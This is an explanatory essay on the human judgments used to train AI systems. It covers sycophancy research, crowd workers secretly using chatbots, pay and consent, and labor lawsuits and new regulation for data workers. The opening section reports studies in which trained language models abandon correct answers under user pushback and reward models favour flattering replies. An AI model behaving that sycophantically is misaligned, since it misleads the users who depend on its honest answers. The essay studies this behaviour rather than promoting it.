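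This was a severe test, because the researchers had generated 4,096 false replies to each misconception and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. Ordinary wrong answers would be less convincing. But training also selects for answers that score well, so a model might eventually learn to write replies like these.

The models in these studies date from 2023. More recently, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Versions trained only to predict text rarely gave up an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training gave up answers under the same pressure. Further training includes both imitating example answers and learning from preferences, so this result alone doesn't show that raters caused the problem.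 Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, pointed out that studies of sycophancy had not measured how people perceive it. A user may find an answer flattering, polite or simply correct, and researchers who count how often a model changes its answer can miss these distinctions.

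Developers now rely less on a single overall impression. They also use rubrics, automatic checks for questions with known answers, and separate tests for sycophancy. OpenAI promised such sycophancy tests after its GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues found a simpler, partial remedy: the reward model selected fewer sycophantic replies when an explicit request for truthful answers preceded the conversation it was scoring. None of these methods measures whether an answer was good for the person a month later.

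### Is the rater a person working without help?

When reCAPTCHA and ImageNet collected their labels, software could not do the task, so a good answer was some evidence that a person had given it. Language models can now do many kinds of writing, so a fluent, complete written answer can be a reason to suspect that the worker used one.

The first well-known estimate came from Mechanical Turk in June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers to summarize medical abstracts and trained a program to recognize ChatGPT's summaries. They also recorded when workers pasted text. Later studies used other methods and gave very different results:

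| Study | Platform and date | What people were doing | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarizing medical abstracts | 33 to 46% of 46 summaries |
| Their follow-up | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarizing medical abstracts | About a third of 168 summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Answering a survey about drones and privacy | 8% of 50 people |
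| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Answering the same survey | 84% of 49 people |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Taking part in more than 127,000 studies | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

The follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), also tested ways to discourage AI use on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the text as an image reduced estimated use from 28 to 16 percent. The AI-assisted summaries were more alike than the others but kept more of the important terms (40 percent against 31 percent). They might have pleased a requester who only wanted good summaries, but would have misled someone who wanted to know how people summarize.

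Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, could not confirm who had used AI, so they inferred it from signs such as pasted text. Their samples were small, but the two platforms differed too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the signs of AI use but made the answers worse.

The newest and most direct estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study and supplied answers to it. About 68 percent had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but they did so in only 1 percent of their submissions, and that rate had not risen in more than three years. Twenty-one people accounted for 64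 percent of the cases.

These results can all be roughly right. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious and easy to hand to a chatbot, while many Prolific studies consist of quick questions that are easier to answer oneself. Sehgal and colleagues may also have missed some AI use, because they saw only ChatGPT conversations and three quarters of the participants regularly used another AI service. People who had used AI to answer studies might also have declined to share their histories.

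The share of people who admit to using AI also depends on the question. According to Stanford's Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers they had used language models in some of their survey work. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 other users whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, 11 percent said yes.

None of these studies looked at people comparing chatbot answers for an AI developer. The risk in that work is that a worker asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, and the developer records the chatbot's preference as a person's. Sehgal and colleagues found that more than half of the AI-assisted submissions involved help with something subjective, such as an opinion or an evaluation, so it is unsafe to assume that people use AI only for facts and make judgments themselves.

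Payment did little to discourage AI use. Requesters approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other submissions, and paid for all 60 in which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI. Researchers who suspect AI use sometimes react more strongly. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers reported seeing AI-generated answers in their crowdsourced data. Of those 44, 39 percent had rejected work and the same share had blocked workers, often because of clues such as a generic writing style.

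Automatic checks can also flag honest people. According to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*, the company's test for open-ended answers tracks more than 15 behaviors, such as pasting and switching tabs, and wrongly flags 0.6 percent of honest answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers involve AI and the test catches every one. It would also flag about 59 of the 9,900 honest answers, so 37 percent of the flagged answers would be honest. That share would be lower if AI use is more common in open-ended answers than in Prolific studies generally, as it probably is. Even so, a flag alone would be a poor reason to refuse payment.

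The test also misses multiple-choice answers and ratings, the usual form of a preference comparison. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included such answers. In February 2026 Prolific added a separate check for AI agents that pose as participants.

Munir and colleagues describe a shift toward projects in which the developer has a model propose a label and a person check it. This saves time, but the person sees the model's answer before forming an opinion and may be more inclined to accept it. If so, agreement between the person and the model is weaker evidence that the label is correct than agreement between two people who answered separately.

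### Do pay and working conditions affect the answers?

There is much less evidence on this assumption. The ESP Game got accurate labels without paying players, and Snow and colleagues got useful ones for an eighth of a cent. These results show that cheap labels can be good when the task is easy, but neither project compared the same work at different rates of pay. The experiments on Mechanical Turk's monopsony varied pay to find out how many people would accept a task, not how well they would do it.

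Working conditions probably affect the feedback people give. Many American data workers said the time estimated for their tasks was often too short for accurate work. The rules for approving payment could matter even more than the amount. Suppose ten people compare two jokes, and seven prefer A while three prefer B. If the requester pays only for answers that match the majority, the three have a reason to predict the majority's answer instead of giving their own. If all three choose A, the requester sees perfect agreement and never learns that anyone preferred B. ESP Game players had a similar incentive when they typed "tree" instead of "oak".

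Workers described this pressure in earlier studies that Munir and colleagues cite. Labelers said that requesters frowned on subjective answers, and that departing from instructions could lead to rejected work and penalties on the platform. Munir and colleagues conclude that requesters manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent. The workers' reports make this believable, but they do not show how many labels it changes. Measuring that would require giving comparable workers the same questions under different payment rules.

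Higher pay may not solve the problem by itself. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in better-paid submissions, even after they adjusted for completion time. People may have more reason to use a chatbot when more money is at stake, or the better-paid studies may have asked for the kind of writing that chatbots do well. The data can't separate these explanations because pay wasn't randomly assigned.

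Some developers have changed how they pay anyway. OpenAI's summarization researchers paid by the hour, which removes the incentive to rush through each item, and Anthropic raised its rate per task. Neither reported a test of whether this improved the data. Vendors now offer lawyers and doctors much higher rates, but that doesn't show whether better pay improves the data either, because those vendors are also hiring different people.

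A trial registered in April 2026 could provide better evidence. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to test how payments and performance bonuses affect who takes an online survey and whether they answer it themselves. They will also test whether moral appeals, penalties and technical barriers reduce the use of AI. The trial is due to end on December 31.

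## What are the people who supply judgments owed, and what have they secured?

Companies might owe data workers better pay even if it didn't improve the data. Writers disagree about this partly because they have different contributors in mind. Someone who typed one extra word to open an email account is in a very different position from someone in Nairobi who labeled descriptions of abuse for less than $2 an hour.

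### A few seconds for a free service

On one view, companies owe unpaid contributors little or nothing. Eric Goldman took this view in *Gmail Terms of Service Apply to reCAPTCHA During Account Formation*, a post about an early ruling on where the reCAPTCHA suit against Google should be heard. He saw the suit as an attempt to "interject employment law into online activities" that were nothing like a job. He compared it with a case against Yelp, in which a court had found that reviewers were volunteers, not employees, and warned that such suits could undermine free services.

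The argument against paying people who solved Google's CAPTCHAs is that the effort was tiny, they would have spent it anyway, and they got something free in return. The free service is a good answer to a Gmail user, but a weaker one to someone who solved a puzzle to buy a concert ticket from another company and got nothing from Google except a sale with fewer bots.

Tiny amounts can also add up to a large gain for the collector. A shop that secretly rounded 100 million bills up by a cent would take $1 million, though no customer would lose enough to complain about. Defenders of reCAPTCHA can reply that the shop's customers are each a cent poorer, while people who solved a reCAPTCHA instead of an ordinary CAPTCHA lost almost no time. This is a good reply to a demand for wages, but it doesn't excuse failing to tell people how their answers were used, when Google could easily have added one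 more sentence under the puzzle.

### Low pay that both sides accept

Paid work raises a different question because the worker gets something in return. When a worker accepts 2 cents for a label, both the worker and the requester end up better off than if the task had never appeared. Philosophers have long argued about such bargains, usually with sweatshops or price gouging as their examples. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer described *mutually advantageous exploitation*, in which both sides agree and gain but one still takes unfair advantage of the other.

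Matt Zwolinski defended many of these bargains in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). A worker who takes a bad job has shown that she prefers it to her other options, he argued, so anyone who abolishes the job to protect her leaves her with something she had already rejected. He also drew on an idea that Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. Applied to Mechanical Turk, it goes like this:

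1. A company that never posts a task does workers no wrong.
2. A company that posts a task for 2 cents makes the people who accept it better off than they would be without it.
3. So if those people agree and nobody else suffers, posting the task can't be worse than posting nothing.

A shipping case that Wertheimer discusses makes this conclusion harder to accept. In a case heard by an English court in 1903, a tug master had refused to throw a rope to a ship in danger unless he was paid £1,000. The ship's captain agreed, and both sides gained, since losing the ship would have cost far more, but the court still cut the payment to £200.

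Defenders of Zwolinski's view can answer that a tug master may have a duty to help a ship in danger, while no requester has a duty to post tasks. That explains why it would have been wrong for the tug master to sail away, but it doesn't show that whatever price two people agree on is fair.

Suppose a label is worth 10 cents to a requester, and a worker would provide it for as little as 1 cent. Any price in between gives them a combined gain of 9 cents. At a price of 2 cents, the requester gets 8 cents of the gain and the worker gets 1. At 9 cents, the shares are reversed. Both would agree to either price and benefit from it, so their agreement and benefit can't tell us which price is fair.

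Wertheimer suggested using the price that a competitive market would produce, where neither side can exploit the other's lack of alternatives. Mechanical Turk seems to fail this test. Dube and colleagues estimated that workers there received less than 20 percent of what their work was worth, or under 2 cents in this example. That estimate was uncertain, and a competitive price could be well below 10 cents if many people were willing to do the work for low pay. Still, pay on Mechanical Turk could have been unfair by Wertheimer's standard even if every worker agreed to it and gained from it.

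Wertheimer separated the question of whether a bargain is unfair from whether the law should forbid it, and Zwolinski's argument is strongest on the second question. With a minimum of 5 cents per label, the requester in the example would still gain 5 cents and keep posting tasks. A requester who valued a label at only 3 cents would stop, and some workers would lose that income. The low competition that Dube and colleagues found suggests that many requesters could have paid more, but it doesn't show how many tasks a minimum would have eliminated.

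Consent also means less when someone has few alternatives. Kauffman recalls that Amazon and its supporters used to argue that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job, but she needed one she could do from home.

### Labor that is cheap because it is hidden

Gray and Suri argue that ghost work is real labor, and that presenting it as automatic makes it easier to underpay. They want workers to have, among other things, benefits that don't depend on a single employer. Krista Pawloski, a worker, makes a similar argument in In These Times, writing that Amazon kept workers anonymous to requesters and to each other "in order to keep our labor cheap and unorganized."

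Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi extended the argument to people who are not paid at all. In *Heteromation and Its (Dis)contents* (2014), they contrasted automation, which tries to remove people from a process, with *heteromation*, their term for handing essential steps back to people. These people get little or none of the money the system makes. Their cases include Mechanical Turk, social media and Foldit, a game in which players help scientists by folding proteins on a screen. The ESP Game also fits, since it gave players the step that image search software could not do.

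Such a broad idea puts very different people in one category. Ekbia and Nardi also discuss League of Legends, a battle game that people play for fun. Pawloski describes Mechanical Turk jobs that showed workers hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, to help train YouTube's moderation software. Ekbia and Nardi could reply that they wanted to point out a pattern found in both cases, in which a company profits from effort it barely pays for. But what the company owes each person still depends on how much of a burden the effort was and whether they could refuse.

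There is also only limited evidence that hiding the work keeps pay low. Anonymity probably made it harder to organize, and workers had to find each other on Reddit and Facebook before they could compare requesters. But Dube and colleagues attribute low pay on Mechanical Turk to how rarely workers left one requester for another that paid more, an explanation that doesn't depend on anonymity. Publicity doesn't necessarily raise pay, either. It probably helped end Sama's project for OpenAI, and most of the labelers lost a monthly bonus when the project ended.

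### Paying for data as labor

Some economists would go further and pay ordinary users. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues wrote that companies treat the data people produce online as capital, a by-product of people's activity that belongs to whoever collects it. They proposed treating it as labor, so that the people who produce it are paid. They argued that paying would encourage people to provide better data and could give them an income if AI took over other work.

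An obvious objection is that each person's share would be tiny. Arena, whose volunteers compare AI models, had annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026 and had reported 3 million monthly users the previous September. If it gave all of its revenue to those users in equal shares:

$100 million ÷ 3 million users ≈ $33 each a year

If Arena set aside 10 percent for them, each would get about $3.30. Hiring typists to do reCAPTCHA's transcription would have cost about $1.50 per thousand puzzles. At that rate, a person who solved one puzzle every day for a year would have earned about 55 cents.

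Equal shares hide large differences between people. At three cents a label, an equal share of the ESP Game's first four months of labels would have been $2.80 per player. If the three cents for each label were split between the two players who agreed on it, the 33 most active players would have earned about $145 each. That is a meaningful sum, although each of them would have played for more than 50 hours to earn it.

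Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought prices were low partly because a few large platforms faced little competition for data. One person's ratings also make almost no difference to a model trained on millions, so a company has no reason to pay any individual for them, though it would pay a great deal to avoid losing everyone's. The economists therefore suggested data unions, which could bargain for many users at once. ChatGPT's users could put pressure on OpenAI while still using the product if they together switched off the setting that allows training on their conversations, but a union would have to persuade millions of people to do this for a few dollars each.

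Payment could also make some data worse. Arena forbids people to sell their votes, and a user who earned money for each thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have a reason to click without reading. The proposal works better for work that takes effort and that someone can check, which companies already pay data workers to do.

### Lawsuits in the United States

Unpaid users have won very little in court. Rojas-Lozano could not use wage laws against Google because she wasn't its employee. Data workers have a better chance because a company pays them, and the dispute is over whether they are employees or independent contractors. Only employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime and rest breaks.

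Steve McKinney, who had worked through Scale AI's freelance platform, Outlier, sued Scale, its staffing firm HireArt and several executives in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used software to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that software took screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale cut pay when a task ran past its time estimate. If pay stopped at the estimate, someone earning $30 an hour who spent 40 minutes on a 20-minute task would get $10, or $15 an hour.

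California's rules favor workers in these disputes. As King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains, the state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

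The second condition is especially hard for a data vendor to meet. A bakery that hires a plumber can show that plumbing isn't its usual business, but Scale sells labeled data, which is what its contributors produce.

No judge decided whether Scale met these conditions. Scale denied liability and agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court had given the settlement preliminary approval when King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, described it. The money is for people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. Before lawyers' fees, the average payment could be at most $1,250 if that group has 10,000 people, or $250 if it has 50,000. Someone who did the same tasks from Texas gets nothing, and other vendors' workers can't cite the settlement as a ruling that they are employees. But it gives vendors a reason to expect similar claims,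 and a worker brought one against Surge AI in May 2025.

Other workers sued Scale over harm to their mental health after being assigned to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse. The US Department of Labor was also investigating the company but dropped the case in May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported. Kauffman notes that the country still has no comprehensive federal law to protect data workers. Two members of Congress, Ed Markey and Pramila Jayapal, have drawn attention to how companies treat these workers, but Kauffman thinks Congress is mostly concerned with what AI will do to other people's jobs.

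### Courts and worker associations in Kenya

The main Kenyan cases involve content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. The cases are also directly relevant to data vendors because one vendor, Sama, employed both moderators and labelers. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, saying Sama had dismissed him for organizing his coworkers. In 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued over losing their jobs when Sama stopped moderating content.

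Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because Sama had hired the moderators and Meta had no staff of its own doing this work there. In June 2023 a labor judge provisionally found that Meta was their main employer. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed against Meta, without deciding what anyone owed the moderators. OpenAI had also treated pay and counseling as Sama's responsibility. If courts apply the Kenyan courts' reasoning to labeling, an AI developer could be liable for how its vendor treats workers.

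Workers also organized. In May 2023, about 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. That July, four former Sama workers on the ChatGPT project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate how foreign technology companies outsource work to the country. In early 2025, Kenyan data workers launched the Data Labelers Association, which is also open to people who work alone on crowd platforms. Like Turkopticon, these groups can collect complaints and give workers a public voice, but a developer that doesn't want to deal with them can move its tasks to another country.

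### New rules in Europe and at the ILO

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. The International Labour Organization adopted a treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), on June 12, 2026. Debate over both focused mainly on delivery riders and drivers, but the rules also apply to online work.

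| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an employee? | Anyone whose work the platform controls, unless the company proves otherwise | Each country decides, mainly from how people actually work and are paid |
| Minimum wage | Employees | Employees, but countries must consider including others |
| Suspending an account | A person must make the decision | Workers can ask for an explanation and a review |
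| Unpaid users | No | No |
| Crowd workers | Yes, if they work in the EU | Yes, in countries that ratify it |
| Vendors' contractors | Yes, if they work in the EU through a platform | Yes, if they work through a platform in a country that ratifies it |

Both sets of rules apply only to paid work, so they leave out Arena's voters and people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Most crowd workers and many freelancers who work for vendors should qualify. People who work in an outsourcing company's office, as Sama's labelers did, probably have to rely on general employment law instead.

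The directive could help a freelancer on a platform such as Outlier. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance and give them a private channel for talking to each other, which Mechanical Turk workers had to build for themselves. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). This could help inspectors find people who work from home for a foreign company.

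Few Europeans can use these rights yet. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, EUobserver). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft.

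A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law, so a data worker in Germany can't yet rely on the directive against a platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for missing the deadline. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers, but such fines go to the EU, not to the workers who went without protection.

The ILO convention took longer to negotiate. Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the workers' rights organization Solidarity Center, recounts that a meeting of experts in 2022 ended without conclusions after employers' representatives walked out. The first round of negotiations in 2025 settled little beyond definitions and scope. The convention was adopted a year later by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it, and the United Kingdom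 abstained. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labeling and content moderation among the kinds of work the convention covers. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion document with detailed guidance.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that a website that only lists jobs would probably not count as a platform, but one that matches, ranks or pays workers probably would. The convention also covers workers whom a platform hires through a chain of subcontractors, and requires each country to decide which company is responsible for what. That would matter to data workers two or three companies away from the developer.

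De Stefano, who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, also thinks the convention should protect an online worker who stops looking at harmful content. It lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an "imminent and serious danger to their life or health" without being penalized. Courts may not agree, because the wording fits a rider in a storm more easily than a labeler whose distress builds up over months.

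The main compromise was over pay. Countries must make sure that platforms pay all workers on time and in full, but they have to guarantee the minimum wage only to employees, so much depends on who counts as an employee. Vogt argues that the duty to classify people correctly strongly supports a presumption of employment like the EU's. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre thinks the article containing that duty leaves countries a lot of room for interpretation. The text contains no presumption, so a government could probably defend continuing to treat most data workers as self-employed.

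The convention requires platforms to give workers information about their pay, their terms and any automated systems that monitor them. It doesn't require platforms to name the customer or explain what the data is for, and it directs countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Katya, who knew Mercor's customer only as "the client", might gain a right to find out why software had suspended her account, but she wouldn't gain a right to know whose model she was training.

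The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect 12 months after two countries have done so, in June 2027 at the earliest. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still asking their labor minister to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a report from BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.
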